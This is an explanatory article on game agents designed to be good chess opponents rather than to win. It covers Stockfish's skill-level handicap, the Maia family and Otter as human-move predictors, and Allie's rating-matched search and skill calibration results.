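# Game agents trained to be good opponents rather than to win

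## What makes a good opponent, and why a strong engine is not one

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns the move it rates best. Engines overtook the strongest human players about two decades ago, and a club player who meets a current one at full strength loses every game. The losses are also hard to learn from. The engine may answer a sensible-looking move with one whose purpose becomes clear only ten moves later, and it gives no reasons. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, a free and widely used engine, the program outputs only evaluations and a best move, and websites add labels such as "blunder". *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes the moves of such engines as inscrutable even to human experts.

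Most game-playing AI is like this because its designers trained it to win. A smaller line of research instead builds agents to play like a human of a given strength, keep a game close, race without ramming other cars, hold a player's interest, or imitate a particular person.

### Measuring the gap

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, a number for playing strength such that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the expected score per game is

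E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, d is zero and E is one half. With a 200-point advantage, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, for instance through 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. After each game, the system raises the rating of the player who did better than the formula predicted and lowers the other player's.

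A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at between 3553 and 3665 depending on the time allowed, based on games against other engines. The average player on Lichess, a chess site, was rated 1525 in 2020. If the two scales were the same, which they are not, a gap of 2,000 rating points would mean that the human would score about one point in 100,000 games. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to establish a rating on the human scale, because a human would first have to draw and win a few games against the program.

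### How game-playing agents choose

Stockfish searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line of moves in units of pawns, then assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself. The depth of a search is the length of these lines, counted in single moves by one player. The starting position has 20 legal moves and later positions usually have more, so a search of every line could not get much past a depth of about 8 or 10. Stockfish searches much deeper by discarding most lines early.

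AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, works differently, and most of the agents discussed later borrow something from it. Its neural network produces a policy and a value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each possible action in a situation a probability. A value estimates how well the game will end for a player from a given position. AlphaZero learned both through self-play, playing against copies of itself and starting from random moves.

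The agent chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations and spends most simulations on the promising ones. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the record of every move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent normally plays the move it has explored most.

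Imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning, uses the same kind of network as self-play but trains it to predict the moves humans made in recorded games. Unlike a self-play policy, which favors moves that tend to win, the resulting policy gives high probability to moves people tend to play, even when those moves lose.

### What "good opponent" can mean

A good opponent can have several properties, and an agent can have one without the others. The easiest to state is matched strength, which means the opponent scores about half the points against the person it faces. A humanlike opponent makes the kinds of moves and mistakes a person would, and in a fuller sense also thinks for as long and resigns when a person would. Fair conduct matters little in chess, where the rules leave few ways to bully anyone, but a great deal in a racing game, where a driver can gain a place by pushing another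 off the track. Some players also want an opponent with a recognizable style, perhaps that of a particular friend or rival.

Another measure of a good opponent is what the person gets out of the game, whether learning or enjoyment. In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Ashton Anderson, one of the researchers behind the human-like engine Maia, complains that engines fall short as teaching tools because they point out every mistake a player made but cannot identify the ones worth working on.

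The aims of playing like a human and giving an even match can conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained a model called Allie on human games and had it play on Lichess, sampling each move from a policy set to the opponent's rating. Its top choice matched the human's move in 55.7 percent of test positions, more than the earlier systems they compared. It was a roughly even match for players rated below 2100, but it scored only 11.1 percent against players above 2400, which corresponds to a deficit of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

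### Weakening a strong engine

The older remedy is to weaken an engine that plays too well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that online platforms and enthusiasts turned to this as engines became less fun and less instructive to play, usually by limiting search depth. An engine that looks only a few moves ahead does lose to people, and the paper tests whether it also plays like the people it loses to.

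"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, on positions from Lichess games between players rated 1100 to 1900. It measured how often each version's top choice was the move the human played. The versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of moves, while Maia, a model trained on human games, matched more than 50 percent. Every version of Stockfish was most accurate on the strongest players, and the best predictor of almost any group, including weak players, was one of the deepest searches. If a shallow search resembled a weak player, the shallow versions would have predicted weak players better than strong ones. A comparable handicap for self-play networks, using a copy saved early in training, also failed to resemble weak players. One such copy of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero,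 matched 40 percent of moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The other common handicap makes the engine choose inferior moves at random. Stockfish has a Skill Level setting that runs from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength, and the Stockfish source code contains the whole procedure:

1. The engine keeps at least four candidate moves, if the position has that many legal ones, and scores each.
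2. It makes its choice when the search reaches a depth of 1 plus the level. At level 0 that is depth 1, at level 10 depth 11. If time runs out earlier, it uses the scores it has.
3. It computes a weakness, w = 120 − 2 × level.
4. It adds a bonus to every candidate's score, equal to (w × g + δ × r) / 128. Here g is how far the candidate falls short of the best one, δ is the distance between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn, and r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1, drawn afresh for each candidate.
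5. It plays the candidate with the highest total.

The developers label step 4 "our magic formula" in a comment. The term with g gives back a fixed share of a move's shortfall against the best move, and the term with r adds a random bonus of up to a little less than a pawn. At level 0, w is 120, so the first term returns 120/128 of the shortfall and leaves a sixteenth of it. The table shows the results for three levels.

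| Skill level | Search depth at the choice | Weakness w | Share of the shortfall that remains | Largest shortfall the engine may still accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 6% | about 15 pawns |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 22% | about 3.5 pawns |
| 19 | 20 | 82 | 36% | about 1.8 pawns |

Suppose the opponent has just captured the engine's queen and the engine can recapture. Recapturing leaves the game level, while each of the other three candidate moves leaves the engine nine pawns down. At level 0, that gap shrinks to a little over half a pawn, which the random draw can outweigh. Counting the possible draws of r, the engine declines to recapture about 19 percent of the time. At level 10, it always recaptures, because the gap is still two pawns, too large for the random draw to outweigh. But if the piece at stake is a knight, worth three pawns, the engine declines to recapture in about 4 percent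 of such positions, even though it has searched eleven half-moves deep and scored the recapture as clearly best.

This is why the engine plays accurately but makes absurd blunders. In a quiet position the top four moves are often nearly equal, so choosing among them at random barely weakens its play, and at the middle and upper levels the engine keeps playing well where a human would play aimlessly. The serious errors come when only one move is good, and those positions are often easy for people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that human moves become easier to predict as the gap between the best and second-best moves grows, and they point out that the only good move is often an obvious one, such as a recapture. The formula doesn't account for how hard a move is for a person to find.

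In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, on a computer-chess forum, Blass described a game in which the second-lowest Lichess level had a checkmate in one move, played another rook move instead and eventually lost to a beginner. He argued that a limit on time or depth could not be the cause, since even the shallowest search finds a mate in one. Another forum member said that the level uses Fairy-Stockfish, a variant of Stockfish, with a skill level of −5, at most 100 milliseconds and a maximum depth of 5. If the variant applies the same formula to negative levels, w is 130, more than the divisor of 128. The bonus then exceeds the shortfall, so a worse move gets a higher total on average, and the engine would tend to avoid checkmate.

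Higher levels also play oddly at times. The Lichess blog post *Stockfish level and its rating* puts level 6 of 8 at a Lichess rating of 2300, with a skill of 11 and a maximum depth of 8. In the forum thread *Stockfish level 6 can't checkmate with king+rook*, a player reported that this level failed to win with a king and rook against a lone king, one of the first endings a beginner learns, and drew under the 50-move rule. The mate was probably more than eight half-moves away, so the candidate moves looked about equal and the engine kept choosing among them at random without making progress. These are single games, and the settings may have changed since, but both failures fit the mechanism.

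Stockfish also lets the user choose a rating instead of a level, and it converts a rating of 1500 to a skill level of about 1.5. According to a comment in the 2026 Stockfish code, the scale runs from 1320 to 3190, and the developers fitted it to games against versions of another engine, Stash. The rating therefore describes how the program performs against engines, and a human with the same rating may play quite differently. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, compared how well an engine set to 1500 and Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 turned an advantage into points. It treats the engine's results as an upper bound for people and in one case lowers an expected score from 0.71 to 0.63 to allow for the difference.

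Both handicaps leave the engine's objective unchanged. The engine still evaluates every position by who will win, and the handicap either cuts the calculation short or overrides its result. A designer who wants an opponent with any of the other properties has to choose an objective other than winning and express it in a form that a computer can train on. The designer also needs a way to check the result other than match scores, which measure little besides strength. The depth-limited versions of Stockfish would have passed a test of strength against weak players, and only a move-by-move comparison revealed that the engine played differently from those players.

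## Maia: predicting the move a human would make

Maia uses the same type of network as AlphaZero, a strong engine, but is trained by imitation learning to predict the move a person would make rather than to win. It then plays the move it predicts. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced it in 2020, along with the move-by-move comparison that later work on human-like chess has adopted. The same research group has rebuilt it twice, as Maia-2 in 2024 and Maia-3 in May 2026. In August 2026 an outside researcher published a related model called Otter.

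### The 2020 design

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took their training data from public Lichess games played between 2017 and November 2019. They sorted the games into bands 100 rating points wide and kept those in which both players fell in the same band. For each of the nine bands from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, they trained a separate network. The networks are named after the lowest rating in their band, so Maia 1500 trained on games between players rated 1500 to 1599. Each network trained on 12 million games, about as many as Leela needs in self-play to get from random moves to superhuman strength.

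Training repeats one small step many millions of times:

1. The network receives a position from a human game, along with the twelve half-moves that led to it.
2. It outputs a policy for that position.
3. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the move the human chose. If p was 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and if p was 0.05 it is 3.0.
4. The program adjusts the network slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller.

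The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people play each move. If 60 percent of players in a band capture in a certain kind of position and 40 percent retreat, the network does best by outputting 0.6 and 0.4. The network also estimates the player's chance of winning, as AlphaZero does, but Maia does not use that estimate to choose a move.

Maia does not search. It evaluates the position once and plays the move with the highest probability. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues later improved accuracy slightly with a search that stays close to Maia's own policy (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021). Including the earlier half-moves in Maia's input raised accuracy by about 3 points. Nothing in the procedure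 is random, so Maia always plays the same move in the same position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore added opening books to the versions that play on Lichess.

### Move-matching accuracy

The test of likeness uses positions from human games that the model did not see in training. In each position one compares the model's top choice with the move the human played, and

move-matching accuracy = (positions in which the two moves agree) / (all positions tested)

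McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games per rating band from December 2019. They excluded games with a minute or less per player, because people in such games often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They also excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, which many players have memorized, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may be moving almost at random. About 500,000 positions per band remained.

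No model can predict human moves with close to 100 percent accuracy. Most positions occur only once, and CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, points out that the same person might play a different move if they saw the same position again. So McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also looked at which players each model predicted best. A model of 1500-rated play should be most accurate for 1500-rated players, and less accurate the further a player's rating is above or below 1500.

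| Model | Band it predicts best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200–1299 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400–1499 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700–1799 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800–1899 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900–1999 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900–1999 | 41.1% |

Each Maia model predicts human moves most accurately near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band above it. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a Lichess blog post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that Maia predicts up to 53 percent of human moves, compared with around 43 percent for Leela and around 38 percent for Stockfish. The figures for Leela and Stockfish are below their best results in the table, and Maia's lead over the strongest Leela is closer to 7 percentage points than 10.

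CSSLab concludes that 1100-rated players have a distinct style. If weak play were just good play with random blunders mixed in, a model of weak players would have nothing extra to learn. The effect is modest. Maia 1100 predicts a little over 50 percent of 1100-rated players' moves, while Maia 1900 still predicts 46 percent, and the two models choose the same move in 65 percent of positions.

### Predicting blunders

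McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They calculate that chance by converting Stockfish's evaluation of a position, using Lichess players' actual results from positions with the same evaluation. Like every model they tested, Maia is less accurate on bad moves than on good ones, but it does better than Leela on nearly all of them. According to Anderson and colleagues, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25 percent of the time even when a player commits a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken.

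Maia could be useful in teaching, because a mistake it predicts is one that many players of that strength make, and so may be worth studying. A mistake it does not predict may have been a slip. Anderson and colleagues show one position in which the models for lower ratings choose a tempting but wrong pawn move, while the models from about 1500 upward do not.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player is about to blunder. They tested it on 18 million moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would score 50 percent. The network got 67.7 percent right from the board alone. Adding the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation raised this to 71.7 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for the best conventional statistical method they tried. Maia itself did much worse at this task.

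### Why the copy can be stronger than the players

Anderson and colleagues report that each Maia plays above the rating of the players it learned from, and they compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Maia plays above that rating because of the last step, where it turns its probabilities into a move.

If capturing is correct in the position where 60 percent of players capture and 40 percent retreat, Maia gets it right every time, because the network has learned both frequencies but always plays the most likely move. In a game with 20 such decisions, the average human in the band would make eight mistakes, while Maia would make none. Maia makes a mistake only when that mistake is the most popular move in the position. It therefore reproduces the errors that players of a given strength share, but not those that vary from person to person. An agent can reproduce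 individual errors too by choosing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, as Allie does.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in Lichess blitz games, which give each player a few minutes in total. They matched each opponent with the Maia model closest in rating. Against players rated around 1100, Maia performed like a player rated 1251.

The advantage seems to disappear at the upper end. Jacob and colleagues found that, for the three Maia models that play on Lichess, each step up in the ratings of the players used for training raised the model's own rating by a much smaller amount. They put Maia 1900's rating hundreds of points below that of the players it imitates, except in bullet games, where each player has about a minute for the whole game.

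The likely explanation is that strong players often choose a move by calculating several moves ahead, and a network without search has to predict that choice without calculating. Averaging still removes individual slips, but it can't supply the missing calculation. The exception for bullet games fits this explanation, since players have no time to calculate in them. So does Jacob and colleagues' finding that the benefit of adding search to Maia grew with the rating of the players it was predicting.

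It is unclear how large the shortfall is. In the games that Zhang and colleagues collected, Maia had a performance rating of 2138 against opponents rated around 2500. No Maia model learned from players rated above 1999, so 2138 is above even the band that Maia 1900 was built to imitate. That is hard to reconcile with a deficit of hundreds of points. But a rating estimated from games against much stronger opponents is not very reliable, and the volunteers knew they were playing a bot, so neither figure is strong evidence alone.

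### Maia-2: one model for all ratings

The nine networks learned separately, so their predictions need not be consistent from one skill level to the next. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, give the example of a puzzle of 1500-level difficulty with a checkmate in one move, which Maia 1100 finds but Maia 1700 misses. This would mislead a student who used the models to see what improvement looks like, because people do not start overlooking a mate in one after gaining 600 points. Tang and colleagues consider this lack of coherence the main obstacle to using Maia for teaching.

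Maia-2 is a single network that receives the ratings of both players along with the position. It works in three stages:

1. A convolutional network, the type also used in image recognition, turns the board into a set of learned features.
2. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each player's rating. There are eleven rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and training determines the numbers for each.
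3. An attention mechanism, which weights some features more heavily than others, combines the two. The rating embeddings enter into the calculation of the weights, so the same position can lead to different features, and different moves, at different ratings.

During training, the network also had to predict simpler facts, such as which moves are legal and which piece the human moved. Tang and colleagues used 169 million games, all of them rapid, which is slower than blitz. The first Maia had mixed the two speeds, although Lichess rates them separately and a rapid rating of 1800 indicates a weaker player than a blitz rating of 1800. Tang and colleagues also included extra games between players of unequal strength, which the first Maia had left out.

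Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 predicts human moves with an average accuracy of 53.25 percent across three rating groups, compared with 51.39 percent for Maia 1500, the best of the older models. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Maia 1500 is a model of 1500-rated players but is tested on all three groups. Using the best older model for each group raises the older system's average to 52.4 percent and reduces the gain from 1.9 points to about 0.8.

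The improvement is clearer in the probabilities than in the top choices. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p penalty, fell from 4.67 for the best Maia model to 4.07. Roughly speaking, the typical probability given to the human's move rose from 21 to 25 percent.

To measure coherence, Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating. Maia passed this test in about 1 percent of positions and Maia-2 in 27 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip means failure. No comparable figure for humans is known, and in some positions stronger players may err more often. In the mate-in-one puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the winning move climbs steadily from 0.22 at 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move is the model's top choice from 1500 upward.

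The opponent's rating had little effect on Maia-2's predictions. Changing it altered the predicted move in at most 6 percent of positions, while changing the player's own rating altered it in up to 22 percent.

Unlike the first Maia, Maia-2 takes only the current position as input, not the moves before it. In principle, a chess player needs almost nothing else to choose well, and leaving out the earlier moves reduced the computation needed for training and let the model handle puzzles that come without a game. The 2020 experiments had already suggested that earlier moves have a meaningful influence on human choices, but Tang and colleagues considered it small. The two models after Maia-2 included the move history again.

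### Maia-3: squares, smooth ratings and history

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3 as a transformer, the attention-based type of network behind language models. A transformer processes its input as a series of units called tokens. Maia-3's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, while Allie's are the moves of the game so far, from which the network has to reconstruct the board.

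Each square's token records which piece, if any, occupies the square now and in each of the seven preceding positions. The network then calculates how the squares relate to one another. In text, nearby words tend to matter most, but on a chessboard a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. Monroe and colleagues therefore added a component that adjusts the links between squares according to the position. One set of links covers many kinds of piece movement in the opening but only king moves by the endgame. The output is also organized by pairs of squares, with a score for each combination of starting square and destination square.

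Maia-3 also drops the rating bands. It learns only two embeddings, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for everyone in between:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the embedding is 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong. At 1600 the mix is 68 to 32. Monroe and colleagues took this method from Allie but changed the endpoints. Maia-2 puts players rated 1599 and 1600 in separate categories but those rated 2000 and 2600 in the same one. In Maia-3, a small change in rating always makes a small change in the input, and the scale continues past 2000.

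To find out what the history contributes, Monroe and colleagues trained versions of a small model with 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The version given only the current position matched 54.0 percent of human moves. Adding the seven preceding positions raised this to 55.4 percent, and adding 31 did no better. Most of the gain came at low ratings. The researchers think earlier moves carry information about the particular player, which helps most where players are least consistent.

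The full model has 79 million parameters and correctly predicts the human move in 57.1 percent of 884,049 positions, which Zhang and colleagues collected from 2022 blitz games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scores 52.0 percent. The original Maia scores 51.6 percent when using whichever of its nine models is closest to the player's rating. The previous record was 55.9 percent, held by Allie, which has 355 million parameters.

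The new design accounts for only part of the 5-point lead over Maia-2, because the test consists of blitz games, which Maia-3 was trained on and Maia-2 was not. The original Maia may also have been at a disadvantage. Monroe and colleagues list it as a model without move history, although the 2020 design used a history of twelve half-moves. If Zhang and colleagues ran it without that history, its 51.6 percent is too low. Comparing Maia-3's own sizes is fairer: it scores 55.4 percent with 5 million parameters, 56.6 with 23 million (the same size as Maia-2) and 57.1 with 79 million.

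Larger models improved accuracy mainly for strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for weaker players levels off at around 50 percent because their choices are partly random. Strong players are more consistent but have subtler reasons for their moves, so a better model can still predict them more accurately.

### Otter: adding the clock

None of the three Maia models takes a player's remaining time as an input. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) adds it to a design based on Maia-2. The model receives the fraction of time remaining on the clock, the format of the game and the last 20 moves. Kumar S trained the 15.3-million-parameter model for about 30 days on a single graphics processor and reports an accuracy of 55.23 percent.

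That figure can't be compared with Maia-3's 57.1 percent, because the test sets differ. Otter's test set has 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, with equal numbers from eleven rating bands, and it includes the opening moves. Kumar S took Maia-2's 53.25 percent from the earlier paper instead of running Maia-2 on the new positions, so Otter's claimed lead of about 2 points over Maia-2 also compares results from different tests.

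| Model | Test positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest of nine | Blitz 2022, openings removed | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Blitz 2022, openings removed | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | Blitz 2022, openings removed | 57.1% |
| Maia-2 | December 2019, openings removed | 53.25% |
| Otter | Rapid 2025, openings included | 55.23% |

Leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game, as the Maia tests do, would raise Otter's overall accuracy to about 55.8 percent, because it matched only 52.09 percent of moves in that part of the game. These figures don't show which model would predict human moves better under the same test conditions.

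The better evidence is Kumar S's comparison of three versions of Otter on the same positions. The version given only the board and the ratings scored 47.61 percent. Adding the move history raised this to 52.85, and adding the clock and game format raised it to 55.23. Kumar S concludes that the main weakness of earlier models is that they don't use move history. But Maia-2 doesn't use it either and scored above 53 percent, though on different positions, and in Maia-3 history added only 1.4 points. Otter's board-only version looks like a weak baseline. The full model's largest advantage over it, 12.6 points, came in the first ten half-moves, when the position nearly determines which moves led to it, so the history can't have added much new information.

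The 2.4-point gain from time information is more interesting, because the model already had the history and the gain appeared in every rating band, including about 2 points among players rated below 1100. Some of what looks like randomness in weak play may therefore be a response to the clock, and the accuracy limit that Monroe and colleagues found without clock data might not apply to a model that has it.

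Kumar S also reports that Otter predicts too few blunders, and attributes this to rare moves counting for little in training. But a well-trained policy would still give rare moves their proper probability. Taking only the most probable move removes them, and also makes Maia 1100 stronger than 1100-rated players.

### Do people learn from Maia, or enjoy it?

All of these results concern how well Maia predicts human moves. The original complaint about engines was that people neither learn much from them nor enjoy playing them, and there is little evidence that Maia is better in either respect.

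The project's website, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, offers a model for any rating from 600 to 2600 and presents Maia as ideal for training, but it cites no study of learning. The papers that introduced Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 do not test whether people improve by playing against the models or studying their predictions. Tang and colleagues left teaching tools to future work and wrote that Maia-2 cannot replace a skilled human coach. An experiment could test for improvement by randomly assigning players to practice against Maia or a weakened Stockfish and comparing their ratings some months later.

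Only one experiment bears on whether people enjoy playing Maia. Tang and colleagues had people on Lichess challenge their bots and randomly assigned each person to Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 41.2 percent of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3 percent after playing Maia. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a slight increase in engagement and further promising evidence that Maia-2 is closer to human play, but a difference of 0.9 percentage points is weak evidence. Rematch requests are also an ambiguous measure of enjoyment, since people make them after losses that annoyed them as well as after games they enjoyed. The experiment compared Maia-2 only with Maia, not with the weakened engines that Maia's designers had set out to improve on.

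## Allie: matching an opponent's rating with human-paced search

Maia predicts which move a person would make, but not how long they would think or when they would resign. It also loses heavily to experts. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on human games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations, and it can run a short search before each move. They wanted it to score about half the points against an opponent of any rating while still playing like a person.

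### A game as a sequence of moves

Allie is a transformer that predicts the next token in a game, as a language model does in a text. A game begins with two tokens for the players' ratings and one for the time control, the time each player has for the whole game. Each move after that is one of 1,968 possible tokens. Zhang and colleagues started from the trained weights of GPT-2 medium, an English-language model, and replaced its vocabulary of words with one of moves.

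Allie was trained on blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. Weaker players had played most of them, so the researchers removed games until each 100-point rating band had roughly the same number. They trained the model on the remaining 91 million games for about 40 passes, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors. More data would probably have helped more than a larger model. Doubling the number of parameters raised move-matching accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, while halving the data lowered it by about 1 point.

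Allie has to reconstruct the board from the moves, but its top choice was legal in 100.0 percent of positions from human games, after rounding. In games of random legal moves, which look nothing like its training data, its top choice was legal 99.9 percent of the time, falling to 96.6 percent when the king was in check and few moves were legal.

Allie makes each rating token by mixing a weak token, for a rating of 500, with a strong one, for 3000. A rating of 1500 is therefore 60 percent weak and 40 percent strong. Maia-3 later adopted this method. If every rating had a separate token, there would have been few games to learn each one from. When Allie plays someone, it sets its own rating token to the opponent's rating.

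### Predicting the move, the time and the result

Allie has three outputs: a policy, the number of seconds a human would take over the move, and a value between −1 (Black wins) and 1 (White wins). For each move in a training game, the penalty is

−log p + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

The first term is the same as Maia's. In the other two, t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and v are the predicted and actual results of the game.

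A squared penalty is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so Allie's value estimates how people with these ratings usually fare from such a position, which can differ from the result of perfect play. In one test game, Black had won a knight for two pawns but could no longer castle. Stockfish gave Black a 77 percent chance of winning. Allie gave White 79 percent, because Black needed a series of precise moves, and Black erred and lost within five moves. In decisive games between players rated within about 10 points of each other, Allie picked the winner from middlegame positions 65.6 percent of the time and Stockfish 62.9 percent. Allie's value is less reliable when the result depends on a sacrifice or a forced checkmate. In another test game, it favored Black although White had a winning queen sacrifice, which the human player found.

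Allie's vocabulary includes a resignation token, which follows the last move of any game that ended in resignation, so the model learns to predict resignations as it learns to predict moves. Allie resigns when this token is more probable than any legal move and the value is below −0.9 from its side, which means an expected score below 5 percent. On the test games, it resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1 percent of those where the human had played on. Each player makes about 35 moves in an average game, so at a rate of 0.1 percent per position, Allie would resign earlier than the human in roughly one game in 30. Most of those games were probably lost anyway, since the value has to be so low before Allie resigns.

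Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times, so they account for about half of the variation. Allie tends to predict too little time for moves that people thought about for a long time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hedging, since players make most blitz moves in under five seconds and a low guess is usually safer.

An opponent's pace matters in blitz because the clock decides many games. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, points out that players facing a bot that replies instantly can't use strategies such as complicating the position to make it use up time. ChessMimic has a separate model for thinking time, which takes both players' remaining time into account but reaches a correlation of only 0.41. Johnson describes Allie's input as including clock readings, which might have explained Allie's higher correlation, but Zhang and colleagues list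 only the ratings, the time control and the moves. ChessMimic's clock model gives a probability for each of 30 ranges of thinking time, whereas Allie predicts a single number. A bot could draw its pauses from those probabilities, so that in similar positions it sometimes moves at once and sometimes thinks for a long time.

### Searching for as long as a person would think

A policy and a value are what Monte Carlo tree search needs, so Allie can search in the same way as AlphaZero, with estimates learned from people in place of estimates learned from self-play. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a different way of combining human predictions with search, writes out the rule. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest

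Q + b × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the move's probability under the human policy, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and b is a constant. The second part is large for moves that people often play and shrinks as the search tries them.

Suppose people capture in 70 percent of such positions and retreat in 30 percent, b is 3.5, and the search runs 50 simulations. If both moves are equally good, about 35 simulations go to the capture and 15 to the retreat, and Allie captures. If the retreat is better by 0.1, the split is about 33 to 17, and Allie still captures. But if the capture averages −0.4 and the retreat +0.2, the split is about 20 to 30, and Allie retreats. The search therefore departs from the usual human move only when that move is clearly worse,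 which is equivalent to penalizing departures from the human policy.

AlphaZero uses the same number of simulations for every move. Zhang and colleagues instead set the number from the predicted thinking time t̂:

number of simulations = c × t̂, rounded down

They chose the constant c so that the average position gets 50 simulations. If the average predicted human thinking time were five seconds, c would be 10, and Allie would run 10 simulations for a prediction of one second and 150 for a prediction of fifteen. They also made b grow with the square root of the number of simulations, so that a long search stays as close to the human policy as a short one. A long search therefore differs from a short one mainly in its better estimates of Q.

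The rule assumes that people spend their time where it helps. An analysis of 12 million Lichess games by Russek and colleagues provides evidence for this. As Johnson summarizes it, people think longer in positions where additional calculation is more useful, and the relationship is closer among stronger players. If the search instead ran until the predicted time was up, Allie would play better on a faster computer. Fifty simulations is very little, since an engine like AlphaZero examines tens of thousands to millions of positions before a move.

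### Skill calibration error

To test whether Allie matches its opponents' strength, Zhang and colleagues sorted the human opponents into groups 200 rating points wide. For each group they calculated Allie's performance rating, which is the rating that would explain its results. They took the opponents' average rating and added a difference that the International Chess Federation assigns to each percentage score: 0 for a score of 50 percent, 193 points for 75 percent. The skill calibration error for a group is then

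error = |performance rating − average rating of the group|

If a bot scores 75 percent against a group with an average rating of 1500, its performance rating is 1693 and its error is 193. If it scores 50 percent against a group averaging 1700, its error is 0. The mean error over the two groups is 96.5, and the maximum is 193.

The group's average rating appears in both terms and cancels out, so the error depends only on how far the bot's score is from 50 percent. By the Elo formula, an error of 49 points corresponds to a score of about 57 or 43 percent, and an error of 146 points to about 70 or 30 percent. Like any match score, the error measures strength, not how humanlike the play is.

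### The games on Lichess

Over several weeks, 2,412 Lichess users played 7,483 blitz games against four versions of Allie and the original Maia model closest to each player's rating.

| System | How it chooses a move | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | Simulations in proportion to predicted thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
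| Allie, fixed search | 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | Draws at random from the policy | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia | Most probable move | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, greedy | Most probable move for a 2500-rated player | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

The greedy version has the largest error because it is set to a rating of 2500 for every opponent. Its purpose was to test how strong the policy could be without search, so its error can't be used to judge a greedy version set to the opponent's rating.

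Part of the 49-point error is probably noise. Five systems shared the games, so each played about 1,500, or nearly 190 per group if the games were spread evenly across eight groups. With that many games, chance alone would give a perfectly matched bot a mean error of around 20 points.

Adaptive search made Allie a worse match for 1100-rated players, against whom it played at 1196 with adaptive search and 1134 without search. Adaptive search had a lower average error because of the stronger groups, where the version without search played far below its opponents' level. A bot that searched less against weaker players might do better than any of the five tested, but the study did not include one.

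### Why experts require search

Without search, Allie performed at 2136 against 2500-rated players, even though its rating token was set to 2500. Like Maia, it has to predict experts' moves without calculating, and the errors in its value estimates suggest that it misses sacrifices and checkmates that only become visible a few moves later. Players who faced this version complained that it lost pieces for no reason, and one, rated 2038, wrote that a dropped piece "seemed to come out of nowhere."

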